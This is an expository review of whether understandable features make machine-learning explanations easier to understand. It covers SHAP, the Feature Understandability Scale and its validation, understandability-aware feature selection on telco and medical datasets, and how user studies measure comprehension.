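# Do Understandable Features Make Model Explanations Easier to Understand? User Studies and Possible Moderators

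## What are features, and why would explanations depend on them?

Explainable AI is the branch of computer science that tries to tell people why a machine-learning model gave a particular output. A model learns a rule from past cases and applies it to new ones, but the rule is often too large or complex for anyone to read directly. So researchers have developed methods that describe a single output in simpler terms, and many of these methods use the model's features as those terms.

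A feature is one input variable of a model. For example, a bank might use a model to screen loan applications. The bank keeps its past applications in a table, with one row per applicant and one column for each recorded fact, such as income or debt. Data arranged this way is called tabular data. Each column is a feature, and each cell holds that feature's value for one applicant. The model takes a new applicant's row and returns a prediction, such as a 70% chance of refusal.

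Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI*, imagine a bank that records loan applicants' "income" and "character". An applicant who is told that the bank refused the loan because of low income knows roughly what went wrong, but one who is told that the reason was low character does not, even if both explanations describe the model equally accurately.

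If an explanation is a statement about features, people who understand the features should understand the explanation, and a designer who wants clear explanations should build the model from clear features. That may well be right, but it is a claim about how well readers will understand a sentence, and a sentence can confuse readers even when they know every noun in it.

### From a prediction to a sentence

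Before a feature can appear in an explanation, someone has to work out how much it mattered to the prediction. A popular tool for this is SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. It adapts a rule from game theory that Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. SHAP treats the features as the players, and the payoff is the difference between the model's average prediction and its prediction for the case at hand. A feature's SHAP value is its share of that difference.

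Suppose the model has two features, income and debt, and gives our applicant a 70% chance of refusal. With no information about the applicant, the expected prediction is the average one, 30%. Given the income alone it is 50%, and given the debt alone it is 40%. How much of the 40-point rise belongs to income? That depends on which feature comes first:

| Order | Credit to income | Credit to debt |
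|---|---|---|
| Income, then debt | 30 to 50: 20 points | 50 to 70: 20 points |
| Debt, then income | 40 to 70: 30 points | 30 to 40: 10 points |
| Average | 25 points | 15 points |

Neither order has a better claim than the other, so SHAP averages them. Income receives 25 points and debt 15. For any number of features the rule is:

φᵢ = Σ ( |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ) × ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) )

Here φᵢ is the SHAP value of feature i, M is the number of features, and v(S) is the expected prediction given only the features in the set S. The sum runs over every set S that leaves out feature i. The difference on the right is the change in the expected prediction when feature i joins S. The fraction weights that change by the share of all possible feature orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. With two features, both weights are one half, which again gives 25 and 15.

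The values always add up, here as 30 + 25 + 15 = 70, and Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy. They proved that only one way of splitting a prediction into a sum of contributions has this property, gives a missing feature no credit, and never lowers a feature's credit when the model changes to rely on it more. The proof takes v as given, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) stresses that the choice of v has its own consequences. For example, the 50% for income alone could be an average over the debts of people with that income or over the debts of all applicants. If low earners borrow differently from everyone else, the two averages differ, and the credit may too. Lundberg and Lee define v in the first way and allow the second as an approximation.

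In *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations*, Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026) use a fixed procedure to turn such numbers into text. They separate the features that pushed toward the predicted outcome from those that pushed against it, and compare each numerical value with the average for that feature. The text then states the prediction, lists the supporting features in order of importance, and ends with a caveat listing any opposing ones. For our applicant, the text would be roughly "The model predicts refusal because the applicant's income of 28,000 is below average and their debt of 15,000 is above average." This leaves out the 25 and the 15, and only the order of the two clauses indicates which was larger.

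Language models can write looser prose from the same material. *Explingo* (Zytek, Pido and colleagues, 2024) gave GPT-4o a list of features with their values and SHAP values, and shows a sample sentence in which a living space of 2,090 square feet adds about $16,400 to a house's predicted price. *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations* (Cedro and Martens, 2026) argues that explanations should go further and read as connected stories, with causes and effects instead of a list. But language models also add assumptions to such stories, and *How good is my story?* (2024) points out that nobody can check these against the SHAP values. However the text is produced, it is still based on the names and values of features.

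### "Only as interpretable as their features"

Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues introduced the phrase in *The Need for Interpretable Features* (2022), drawing on their years of building models for people with no training in machine learning. Even a regression, one of the simplest kinds of model, can be impossible to follow if its inputs are obscure.

Their most telling case is child-welfare screening, which Zytek, Liu and colleagues (2021) had studied in *Sibyl* with 19 social workers and supervisors in a Colorado county. Teams of screeners there spend five to ten minutes on each report of possible abuse before deciding whether the county should investigate. A model used 461 features to estimate how likely the child was to be removed from home within two years, giving a risk score from 1 to 20. The researchers added explanations showing how much each feature contributed to the score.

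Most of the screeners' confusion and distrust came from the features, rather than from the model or the type of explanation, even though people had picked the features by hand and labelled them in plain English. One label read "role of child is sibling is FALSE". Screeners also could not connect risk with features recording that the family received food aid. In one explanation, missing birth dates for both parents significantly lowered the risk, and one expert could not imagine how that would protect a child.

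This is good evidence about where experts stumble, since it comes from people who make these decisions for a living, but it is weaker evidence that improving the features would help. Zytek and colleagues report no test of whether the screeners understood more after the features were improved. In an interview with Zewe (2022), in *Building explainability into the components of machine-learning models*, Zytek did say that the team had retrained the child-welfare model on interpretable features alone and lost almost no performance, but that result doesn't show that the features made the model's explanations easier to understand.

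The 2022 paper also argues that "interpretable" is too coarse, and replaces it with a list of properties. The table below uses the paper's examples, which concern an imaginary model that predicts a car's top speed. "Quality" combines other features, and "x12" is an arbitrary engineered variable that happens to predict well.

| Property | Meaning | Has it | Lacks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable | Users know the words or codes in its name | Horsepower | x12 |
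| Human-worded | The wording is the one users find most natural | Colour | "Colour is blue" (true or false) |
| Understandable | It refers to something real that users can reason about | Horsepower | Normalised horsepower |
| Meaningful | Users have reason to think it relates to the outcome | Horsepower | Colour |
| Abstract concept | It combines several measurements into one idea | Quality | Horsepower |
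| Trackable | Users can trace it back to the raw data | Yearly miles travelled | Quality |
| Simulatable | Users could recompute it from the raw data | Total miles travelled per year | Yearly miles travelled |
| Predictive | It correlates with the outcome | x12 | Colour |
| Model-compatible | The model accepts its format | Horsepower | Colour |
| Model-ready | It has the exact form that the developers intended for the model | Normalised horsepower | Horsepower |

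"Understandable" is a single row in this table, but Rossberg and colleagues set out to measure a broader kind of feature understandability, which includes a feature's meaning, its measurement and its values.

Developers care most about the last three rows, and features that suit them can be harder for everyone else to understand, as x12 is. Users' preferences also differ. Zewe describes hospital clinicians who wanted to see a patient's original heart-rate values rather than a trend computed from them. A group of learning scientists, by contrast, preferred to see counts such as forum posts combined into "participation".

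### The word, the value and the reason

An applicant may not understand the explanation for a refusal because a feature's name is unclear. "Character" is an ordinary English word, but as a column in a bank's table it could mean a manager's impression, a repayment record or the result of a questionnaire. Acronyms are a more obvious example. *Improving Explanations* (Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2026) includes an explanation that attributes a prediction of smoking partly to a "gtp" of 127.00, without saying that gtp is a liver enzyme.

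Other readers know what a feature's name means but not how to interpret its value. Rossberg and colleagues ask people who rate features to imagine the sentence "The customer did not get a loan because their Credit Score was 56.95". Many people know what a credit score is, but nobody could tell from this sentence whether 56.95 is high. It is a little below the middle of the range in this example, which runs from 18.4 to 118.65. Unfamiliar units may also be why raters gave "hearing (right)" a low score, even though the words are simple.

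Sometimes the software creates this problem. *Pyreal* (Zytek, Wang and colleagues, 2023) shows two displays of the same house-price prediction. One gives the median income of the block as 1.23, the form the model uses, and the other as $34,231. Adding "above average" or "below average", as the recipe for loan sentences does, is a less precise remedy, because a debt just over the average and a debt ten times the average get the same description.

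Readers can also understand a feature's name and value without seeing why the feature bears on the outcome, as with the missing birth dates. Cedro and Martens give a credit example in which an applicant's age of 22 is the strongest factor in favour of a good rating. The age is easy to understand, but it isn't clear why being young would make someone a safer borrower. SHAP can't explain this because it measures how the prediction moves with a feature, and the reason for the movement lies in the data or in the world.

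Closing one of these gaps can leave the others open. If the bank renamed "character" as "repayment record", applicants would know what the feature referred to, but those with a repayment record of 6 would still not know whether 6 was good or bad. The Feature Understandability Scale, a questionnaire built by Rossberg and colleagues, has items on all three gaps.

### Clear is not the same as faithful

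Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model did. A faithful explanation can still be useless to the reader, as a printout of 461 SHAP values would be to most parents under investigation. "We refused the loan because your income was too low" is easy to understand, but it is unfaithful if the refusal was mostly due to "character".

Zytek and colleagues describe how a developer could exploit this. Suppose a model that predicts reoffending raises the risk for people who are Black. If the developer folds race into a broad feature called "socioeconomic factors", the explanation no longer shows the effect of race. Combining features just to make an explanation tidier can also hide what the model did, though to a lesser degree. Many models cannot take in categories directly, so developers split a feature such as contract type into several yes-or-no columns. Explanations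 then contain odd statements, such as that a customer's contract category "is not One year". According to Rossberg and colleagues, an explanation that merged the columns again would probably read better, but it would be somewhat less faithful because the model used the separate columns.

A bank that wants its explanations to use understandable features could train its model on every column and mention only the clear ones to applicants. Rossberg and colleagues observe that this avoids any loss of accuracy but makes the explanation less authentic, because it may leave out features that affected the prediction. In the two-feature example, not mentioning debt would leave 15 of the 40 points unexplained. The bank could instead drop "character" before training. The model would then never use it, so the bank would have no need to hide it, though the predictions might get worse. In their 2026 papers,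 Rossberg and colleagues choose the features before training.

### The open question

Suppose a bank replaces "character" with "income". A member of the public might find the new explanations far easier to understand, while a loan officer who knows how the bank scores character might notice no improvement. Knowledge of lending would then be a moderator, a variable that changes the size or direction of another variable's effect.

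A moderator is a factor that changes how much clear features improve understanding. Graduates might answer 80% of questions correctly after reading explanations with clear features and 70% after reading ones with obscure features, while non-graduates score 60% and 50%. Graduates do better with both kinds of explanation, but clear features add ten percentage points for both groups, so education is not a moderator. If non-graduates scored 60% and 30% instead, clear features would add thirty points for them, and education would be a moderator.

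Near the end of the 2025 paper that introduced their scale, Rossberg and colleagues asked whether understandable features consistently lead to more understandable explanations, or whether researchers also need to consider moderators such as "domain, education level, or explanation length".

"Domain" is ambiguous here. Elsewhere in the paper it usually means a subject area, as when the authors test their scale on features from the domains of hiring, medicine and loans. But they also write of the user's "domain knowledge", which is a property of a person rather than a dataset. The list doesn't make clear which sense is meant, because it includes both a property of the reader (education level) and a property of the text (explanation length).

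The two readings have to be tested differently. Researchers could test whether subject area matters by comparing explanations about loans with explanations about blood tests. To test whether knowledge matters, they could give the same blood-test explanations to nurses and to people with no medical training. Rossberg and colleagues ran the first user study of the idea in 2026, with mixed results. It covered two subject areas but did not compare readers by what they knew.

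## How is a feature's understandability scored and used to choose features?

Rossberg and colleagues define understanding as the ability to grasp a concept well enough to explain it to someone else. To test this directly, a bank would have to ask people to explain every column in its table and mark their answers. The Feature Understandability Scale (FUS) is a substitute that takes less work. People from the intended audience rate how far they agree with eight or nine statements about a feature, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and the mean of their ratings is the feature's understandability score. A developer can then use the scores to help decide which features to give the model.

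### Making the questionnaire

The authors first collected candidate items from earlier research. Interview studies had found that people often care more about a model's data than about how the model works, and want to know the normal range of a feature's values. The authors took ten of the first items from two existing questionnaires for rating finished explanations and reworded them to apply to a single feature.

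Six experts in explainable AI and related fields then criticised the draft and asked for items on a feature's possible values and on whether users could change their own value for it. Two focus groups, one with two members of the public and one with three, objected to vague words such as "trust" and "reasonable", and to items that made them guess what other people would understand. A pilot survey of 89 people led to simpler wording and left 28 items.

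One focus-group participant also suggested asking whether a feature was fair, and gave the example of postcodes in mortgage decisions. The authors rejected the suggestion because they thought fairness was unrelated to whether someone understands a feature. However, both final versions of the scale include an item on fairness.

In August 2025 they recruited 1,440 adults in six English-speaking countries through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each person rated three of nine features. The nine features came from hiring (recruitment strategy, personality score and degree), medicine (body mass index, total cholesterol and tumour stage) and lending (credit score, debt and type of loan).

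The ratings from half of these people went into an exploratory factor analysis, which looks for groups of items whose ratings rise and fall together. For example, raters who agreed that they knew what a numerical feature measures usually also agreed that they knew what it represents (a correlation of 0.73, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Ratings of whether the model should use the feature and whether its influence is fair had a correlation of 0.72. Correlations between items from different pairs were only 0.26 to 0.31. The analysis attributes each group to an unobserved variable, called a factor, and estimates how strongly every item depends on each factor, which is called the item's loading.

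The authors dropped items that loaded weakly on every factor or substantially on more than one, then used their judgement to remove near-duplicates. The table lists the remaining items, shortened, with their loadings in brackets.

| Factor | Numerical features | Categorical features |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding and Measurement | I understand its units (0.63) | I understand how someone assessed the categories (0.87) |
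| | I can tell if a value is high or low (0.66) | I understand the order of the categories (0.87) |
| | I know what it measures (0.85) | I could verify which category applies (0.67) |
| | I know what it represents (0.83) | I understand all its possible values (0.80) |
| | I could easily find a definition (0.78) | I know what it represents (0.78) |
| | | I need no support to understand it (0.73) |
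| Feature-Outcome Relation | The model should use it (0.88) | The model should use it (0.79) |
| | It is important for the outcome (0.85) | It is important for the outcome (0.74) |
| | Its influence on the outcome is fair (0.87) | Its influence on the outcome is fair (0.87) |

A pattern found by searching one sample can be due to chance. The researchers therefore ran a confirmatory factor analysis on ratings from the other 720 participants. They fixed in advance which items belonged to which factor, then checked how well this model reproduced the correlations in the new ratings. They also tested a model in which all the items measured a single factor. In the table below, CFI and TLI measure how much better each model fits than one in which the items are unrelated, so higher values are better. RMSEA and SRMR measure the remaining error, so lower values are better.

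| Fit measure | Authors' limit | Numerical, two factors | Numerical, one factor | Categorical, two factors | Categorical, one factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFI | at least 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.68 | 0.99 | 0.88 |
| TLI | at least 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.55 | 0.98 | 0.83 |
| RMSEA | at most 0.08 | 0.081 | 0.260 | 0.051 | 0.160 |
| SRMR | at most 0.08 | 0.032 | 0.150 | 0.028 | 0.081 |

The two-factor models fit well, although the numerical one misses the authors' RMSEA limit by a trivial 0.001. The items within each factor are also consistent with one another. McDonald's omega, which estimates how much of the variation in a factor's total comes from the factor rather than from noise, lies between 0.85 and 0.92, and the authors count anything above 0.7 as acceptable. The paper reports that the factors explain 51.3% of the variance for numerical features and 57.1% for categorical ones. These figures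 look too low, apparently because the authors divided by ten items in both cases. Dividing by eight for numerical features and nine for categorical ones gives 64% and 63%, so the mistake makes the scale look slightly worse than it is.

### Do high scores mean that people understand?

A good fit suggests that the items belong together, but it doesn't show what they measure. *Scale Development and Score Validation* (Badenes-Ribera, Silver and Pedroli, 2020) treats factor analysis as only one part of validating a scale. Another is predictive validation, which here could mean checking whether people who give a feature high ratings can answer questions about it correctly. Rossberg and colleagues did not do this. They asked participants whether they agreed that they knew what total cholesterol measures, but didn't ask them to explain it.

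Snibsøer, Ciliska and colleagues (2018) tested the accuracy of such self-ratings in *Self-reported and objectively assessed knowledge of evidence-based practice terminology among healthcare students*. Students in Norway and Canada rated their understanding of 18 research terms from 1 ("never heard the term") to 5 ("understand and could explain to others"). The top rating closely matches Rossberg and colleagues' definition of understanding. Each student then had to explain six of the terms in writing, and the researchers marked the answers on the same five levels.

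On average, the 287 students in the analysis overrated themselves on all 18 terms. For "publication bias", the mean self-rating was 3.18 and the mean mark was 1.23. Blank answers received the lowest mark, so students who didn't make the effort to answer may account for part of the gap.

A developer could still use inflated scores to choose features if people inflated them all equally, because the developer only needs to know which features score higher. The students' self-ratings partly matched the order of their marks. The three terms they rated highest were among the four they explained best, but "publication bias" came seventh in the self-ratings and last in the marks. Across all 18 terms, the two rankings have a correlation of about 0.6. Self-ratings can probably show that "age" is easier to understand than "gtp", but they may not put features of similar difficulty in the right order.

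The agreement between individual students' ratings and their marks also varied across the terms they rated. On a measure where 1 is perfect agreement, "forest plot" scored 0.69 and "dichotomous outcome" 0.67, while "clinical importance" scored 0.06 and "absolute risk" 0.04. Students seem to have known when a technical term was new to them, but to have been worse at noticing when familiar words had an unfamiliar meaning, though there are exceptions. If so, the FUS may be least reliable for features such as "character", the kind of feature that motivated it.

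*Understanding Informed Consent*, a survey of patients in Romania, similarly found only a moderate correlation between how well patients thought they understood consent information and how well they did on a test of it. Familiarity with medical terms was not associated with the test results.

Scores may also mean different things in different groups. Suppose a nurse disagrees with "I know what this feature measures" because she knows several ways of measuring it, while someone with no medical training agrees because the name sounds familiar. The nurse's lower rating would reflect greater knowledge. Researchers look for such problems by testing measurement invariance, which is whether the items relate to the underlying factors in the same way in every group (*WISC-V Measurement Invariance According to Sex and Age*).

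*Psychometric properties of the Arabic Perceived Digital Well-Being Scale* reports such a test. The researchers divided young Saudi adults into three groups by education and fitted the same factor model to each. They then forced the loadings, and later other parts of the model, to be equal across the groups. The fit hardly worsened, so they concluded that the groups' scores were comparable. Rossberg and colleagues have not tested the FUS in this way, although they suggest repeating their analysis with samples split by gender, ethnicity or education. Until someone does, we can't tell whether a difference in scores between graduates and non-graduates reflects a difference in understanding or in how the two groups answer questionnaires.

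### Understanding and approval in one number

The "Feature-Outcome Relation" items cause a separate problem, because a rater can understand a feature perfectly and still think it unimportant, unfair and wrong to use. The table shows invented ratings for two features of a loan model. "Solvency index" is a made-up measure that sounds official.

| Item | Number of children | Solvency index |
|---|---|---|
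| I understand its units | 5 | 2 |
| I can tell if a value is high or low | 5 | 2 |
| I know what it measures | 5 | 3 |
| I know what it represents | 5 | 3 |
| I could easily find a definition | 4 | 3 |
| The model should use it | 1 | 5 |
| It is important for the outcome | 2 | 5 |
| Its influence on the outcome is fair | 1 | 5 |
| **Understandability score** | **3.5** | **3.5** |

Number of children and the solvency index both score 3.5, but for opposite reasons. Number of children averages 4.8 on the five understanding items and 1.3 on the three approval items, while the solvency index averages 2.6 and 5. A bank that wanted clear explanations would have no reason to treat the two features as equal.

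There is a case for including some of these items, because an applicant who can't see why a feature matters will find the explanation puzzling, as screeners did with the missing birth dates. Zytek and colleagues list "meaningful" as a property of features for this reason. The item on importance may capture some of this, but raters can believe a feature is important without knowing whether it raises or lowers the prediction. After the focus groups, Rossberg and colleagues added two versions of a more direct item, on whether the rater knows how a change in the feature's value would affect the outcome, but neither made it into the final scale.

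The fairness item is harder to defend as a measure of understanding. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021), a review of empirical studies, reports that people considered race and political affiliation less fair as inputs than age and health status. People know what race is, so a lack of understanding is unlikely to explain why they considered it less fair. *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2018) gives the example of a tool for predicting reoffending that uses defendants' answers about whether they took heroin, cocaine or crack as juveniles. The question is easy to understand, but people who consider the answer private may think it unfair to use.

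The factor analysis is also evidence against using a single average. A one-factor model fitted the numerical ratings very badly, and the two factors had a correlation of only 0.44 (0.68 for categorical features). The authors concluded that the scale has two parts, but they score each feature by averaging all the items. Reporting a separate mean for each factor would take little extra work and make the score much easier to interpret.

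### Choosing features with the scores

In October 2026, Rossberg and colleagues used a procedure that relies on random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree sorts cases through a series of simple questions about their features.

1. Rank the features by importance. The authors did this by recursive feature elimination, which means training a random forest, removing the feature that contributes least, and repeating.
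2. Plot the importances from highest to lowest and find the elbow, the point where the curve stops falling steeply. Discard the features after it.
3. Of the features that remain, keep the five with the highest understandability scores.
4. Train a new random forest on those five.

For comparison, they trained an importance-only model on the five top-ranked features. They limited both models to five features to keep the explanations short.

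Here is a smaller version for the bank, with invented numbers, that keeps three features instead of five:

| Feature | Importance | Understandability score | Importance-only choice | Understandability-aware choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repayment record | 0.24 | 3.6 | Yes | Yes |
| Character | 0.21 | 2.8 | Yes | No |
| Income | 0.18 | 4.5 | Yes | Yes |
| Debt | 0.15 | 4.3 | No | Yes |
| Credit utilisation | 0.12 | 3.1 | No | No |
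| *Elbow* | | | | |
| Age | 0.04 | 4.7 | No | No |
| Postcode | 0.03 | 4.0 | No | No |
| Phone type | 0.03 | 4.4 | No | No |

The importances drop sharply after credit utilisation and then level off, so the bank discards the last three features, including age, even though age has the highest understandability score in the table. Of the five features left, income, debt and repayment record have the highest scores. Debt therefore replaces "character", and the mean score rises from 3.63 to 4.13.

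The choice of features depends heavily on where the cut is made. If the bank kept all eight features at the cut, it would choose age, income and phone type, whose combined importance is only 0.25, compared with 0.57 for its actual choice. If it kept only the top three, the understandability scores would not affect the choice. The cut also limits how much the two models can differ. When eight features pass the cut and the procedure keeps five of them, those five must include at least two of the five most important features.

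### What the method chose

Rossberg and colleagues have tried this approach twice on the same two public datasets. The telco dataset has 19 features for 7,043 phone company customers, and the model predicts who will leave. The medical dataset has 24 features for 55,692 people, and the model predicts who smokes.

The first attempt was a proof of concept that Rossberg and colleagues presented at an explainable AI conference in July 2026. They collected the ratings in autumn 2025 by sharing a survey through their networks. After they removed incomplete and very fast responses, 54 of the 163 respondents remained, which left about 13.5 ratings per feature. They subtracted each score from 6 to turn it into a cost, matching earlier work on selecting features that are expensive to obtain. They always took the ten most important features, rather than looking for an elbow, and kept the five with the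 lowest costs.

For the October study, the researchers recruited paid participants in the United States, the United Kingdom and Ireland, and collected about 30 ratings per feature. The table shows both sets of results, with the April costs converted back into scores. Balanced accuracy is the average of the model's accuracy on each of two groups, such as smokers and non-smokers, so guessing gives about 50%.

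| Study, dataset and model | Mean score, importance-only | Mean score, understandability-aware | Balanced accuracy, importance-only | Balanced accuracy, understandability-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April, telco, decision tree | 3.85 | 4.16 | 74.56% | 73.08% |
| April, telco, random forest | 3.94 | 4.24 | 75.05% | 75.26% |
| April, medical, decision tree | 3.44 | 3.80 | 76.05% | 75.57% |
| April, medical, random forest | 3.44 | 3.80 | 75.70% | 75.49% |
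| October, telco, random forest | 3.96 | 4.16 | 75.35% | 75.25% |
| October, medical, random forest | 3.54 | 3.79 | 75.40% | 75.54% |

Choosing clearer features lowered accuracy by at most 1.5 percentage points, and in two of the six comparisons accuracy rose slightly. The gains in understandability were also modest. In October they were about a fifth of the gap between the best and worst features in each dataset, but only 5% or 6% of the distance from 1 to 5 on the scale. They could in principle come entirely from approval, since a rise of half to three quarters of a point on the three "Feature-Outcome Relation" items would produce them even if nobody understood the new features any better.

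The medical features seem to have become clearer. In October, age and weight replaced gtp (a liver enzyme) and serum creatinine, while height, gender and haemoglobin appeared in both models. It is less obvious that the telco features became clearer. Internet service, monthly charges and total charges replaced tenure (how long someone has been a customer), online backup and online security, while technical support and contract stayed.

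The selection also seems unstable. In April, the understandability-aware medical models used age, gender, waist measurement, fasting blood sugar and LDL cholesterol. Of these, only age and gender appear in the October selection from the same data. The authors had changed both the raters and the method for ranking importance, so either change could explain the difference.

Small samples of raters make this worse. If individual ratings of a feature had a standard deviation of 0.8, the mean of 30 ratings would have a standard error of about 0.15, and two features whose true scores differed by 0.2 could easily end up ranked in the wrong order.

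### Narrow ranges and a puzzle about hearing

No feature in either study had an extreme score:

| Dataset | April 2026 range | October 2026 range |
|---|---|---|
| Telco | 3.12 to 4.30 | 3.52 to 4.52 |
| Medical | 2.62 to 4.12 | 2.94 to 4.00 |

The features may not have been very difficult. The authors also suspect that some people chose neutral answers out of indifference and that others claimed to understand more than they did. Raters probably judged each feature against the others in the same survey, which would pull scores towards the middle of the scale. Each person saw only one dataset, so the authors warn against concluding that the telco features are clearer than the medical ones.

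In the April medical data, "hearing (left)" had the lowest score, 2.62, and "hearing (right)" did comparatively badly in October. The unfamiliar units may be the reason, as the authors suspect. That explanation works less well for "Partner", the lowest-scoring telco feature in April, because it records whether a customer has a partner and has no units.

Another possible explanation is that raters understood the hearing and partner features but marked them down as unimportant or inappropriate. It isn't obvious why hearing would indicate whether someone smokes, or why having a partner would affect whether someone leaves a phone company. If raters marked the features down for this reason, the proposed remedy of giving them a key to the values would not help much.

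### The price of stopping at five

The accuracy figures above compare one five-feature model with another. A hospital would also want to know how a five-feature model compares with one that uses all the data.

In the October study, a random forest with all 24 medical features had a balanced accuracy of 83.1%, averaged over 50 random splits of the data into training and test sets. The two five-feature forests reached about 75.5%, whether or not understandability played a part in choosing the features. Most of the loss of more than seven percentage points therefore seems to come from limiting the number of features.

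The published figures also imply that the understandability-aware forest identified more smokers than the full forest (95% versus 87%) but wrongly labelled more non-smokers as smokers (about 44% versus about 21%).

This comparison isn't entirely fair, because the authors tuned the settings of the five-feature forests and left most of the full forest's at their defaults. Tuning may explain why, on the telco data, both five-feature forests (about 75.3%) did better than the forest with all 19 features (73.3%). But tuning would be more likely to improve the full medical forest than to harm it, so the performance lost by using only five features may be larger than these figures suggest. Rossberg and colleagues are right that choosing understandable features barely reduces performance once a developer has decided to use only five, but on the medical data, the larger loss came from limiting the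 forest to five features.

### When one feature becomes several columns

One-hot encoding splits a categorical feature into yes-or-no columns, one for each possible value. For example, a phone contract type that can be month-to-month, one-year or two-year becomes three columns, and a customer on a two-year contract has the values 0, 0 and 1.

In the April study, Rossberg and colleagues gave each of these columns the score that raters had given the whole feature. "Contract" had the best score in the telco data, 4.30, so each of its columns was a separate candidate for the five places with that score. The understandability-aware random forest used "month-to-month" and "one year", and the decision tree used "month-to-month" and "two year". Contract therefore filled two of the five places in each model and was counted twice in the mean score. But raters had judged only the word "Contract", not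 the awkward statements that the columns produced.

The authors suggest merging the columns again, though they expect this to reduce faithfulness somewhat. They also suggest giving more weight to the items about a feature's categories when calculating its score. Zytek and colleagues also recommend merging, and noted in 2022 that two popular programming libraries had tools for splitting categories into columns but none for merging them again.

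Merging the three contract columns requires care with SHAP values. *Accurate Shapley Values for explaining tree-based models* (Amoukou, Salaün and Brunel, 2021) shows that the sum of the columns' values generally differs from the value the original feature would have received.

This happens because SHAP averages over the orders in which features can be added. If a model has only income and contract as features, income comes first in half of the orders. Once contract is split into three columns, income comes first in only a quarter of them. This can change the credit for income and, because the values must add up to the same total, the credit left for contract. In the paper's numerical example, encoding even changed the sign of a feature's contribution, so a feature that raised the prediction could appear to lower it.

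Amoukou and colleagues solve this by treating the three columns as a single player, and prove that the group then receives exactly the credit of the original feature. *groupShapley* (2021) recommends the same approach. The objection about faithfulness therefore looks weaker than Rossberg and colleagues suggest. The merged value correctly gives the contract's total effect but leaves out how the model divided that effect among the columns, which few customers would want to know. The explanations in the October study state the category directly, for example that a customer's contract is month-to-month.

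### Other ways to make the trade

Rossberg and colleagues call their procedure a filter method because it selects features before the final model is trained. Filter methods are quick and easy to follow, but they can miss features that are useful only in combination. Rossberg and colleagues name two alternatives that might do better.

A wrapper method trains the model on many sets of features and compares the results. It could reward sets for their understandability scores as well as their accuracy, but the medical dataset alone has 42,504 possible sets of five features, so the developer would need a way to test only some of them.

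An embedded method makes the choice during training. Models learn by reducing a measure of their errors, and the developer can add a penalty for obscure features to that measure. A simple version would be:

total = prediction error + λ × Σ (6 − understandability score)

The sum covers the features that the model uses, and λ sets how much understandability matters. In the invented loan table, replacing "character" (2.8) with debt (4.3) lowers the sum by 1.5. If λ is 0.01, the swap is worthwhile as long as it adds less than 0.015 to the prediction error. If λ is 0, understandability has no influence. Rossberg and colleagues propose a weight of this kind so that developers can balance accuracy and understandability to suit the audience. A bank might set it higher for explanations to applicants than for explanations to its own analysts. Rossberg and colleagues also warn that embedded methods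 are poorly suited to data in which one outcome is much rarer than the other.

All these methods would still need a rule for combining the scores of several features. The mean is the same for five features that score 4.0 as for four that score 4.5 and one that scores 2.0, but a single obscure term might make someone give up on an explanation. Rossberg and colleagues raise this possibility, since the April medical explanations still contained two specialised terms after the selection, down from three. If one bad feature can spoil an explanation, setting a minimum score for every feature would make more sense than maximising the average.

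Filtering after training removes obscure features from the explanation but not from the model, so it would preserve the full forest's accuracy of 83.1% on the medical data. However, the explanation would be less faithful to the model. If the model labelled someone a smoker mainly because of gtp, the explanation might mention only their age and height.

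## How can a user study tell whether an explanation has been understood?

Rossberg and colleagues first used understandability scores to choose a model's features in April 2026. They concluded that the new explanations were more understandable "at face value", meaning that they had looked at some examples and thought the new ones seemed clearer. They had not yet asked any users, though they planned to.

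The researchers may well have been right, but people who have worked with a dataset for months are poor judges of how its columns look to someone new to it. The researchers also knew which explanations they hoped would be better.

Most research on explainable AI stops before testing explanations on people. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched a large database and found 18,254 papers on the subject. Only 253 had a title or abstract that mentioned something like a "user evaluation" or a "human experiment". The researchers reviewed those 253 by hand and found that 128 had tested an explanation method on people, or 0.7% of the original 18,254.

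The true share is probably much higher, because the search missed every paper whose abstract described its user study in other words. Suh and colleagues argue that even a tenfold error would only bring the figure to 7%. But they also cite two smaller surveys in which the share was much higher, though still a minority. In one, about one in five papers from leading AI conferences had tested explanations on users. In the other, 8 of 25 papers on explaining systems that learn by trial and error had done so.

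Some of the papers that Suh and colleagues reviewed didn't test their method, on the grounds that it was explainable by design. A developer who has chosen understandable features could make the same argument. The tests that were run were often weak. Thirteen of the 128 papers didn't report how many people took part, and many simply asked participants whether they thought the method was explainable.

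### Six questions about one refusal

Suppose a bank sends an applicant this explanation: "The model predicts refusal because your income of 28,000 is below average and your debt of 15,000 is above average." Researchers could test whether people understand it with any of the following questions.

| Measure | Sample question | What counts as a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Rating scale | How far do you agree that the explanation provides useful information? | Nothing, since it asks for an opinion |
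| Forced choice | Do you understand this explanation better than one that mentions "character"? | Nothing, since it asks for an opinion |
| Content quiz | Which feature did more to raise the predicted chance of refusal? | Income, because the text lists features in order of importance |
| Output check | Someone else has the same explanation, but the prediction beside it is "approve". Do the two fit together? | No |
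| Forward simulation | What will the model predict for someone who earns 60,000 and owes 2,000? | Whatever the model does predict |
| Decision performance | (To a loan officer) Will you follow the model's advice? | Yes if the advice is good, no if it is bad |

Rating scales and forced choices measure perceived understanding, which is how well users say they understood an explanation. The other measures have right answers, so they can measure comprehension, which is what users can correctly do or answer after reading the explanation. However, someone who has understood very little can still score high on any of them.

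### Ratings and choices

In *Development of a Human-Centred Psychometric Test for the Evaluation of Explanations*, Vilone and Longo (2023) built a questionnaire for rating explanations produced by AI methods. They revised it after a pilot study, then examined which items grouped together, how consistent the answers were, and how the answers compared with a set of quantitative measures. They judged the questionnaire valid and reliable.

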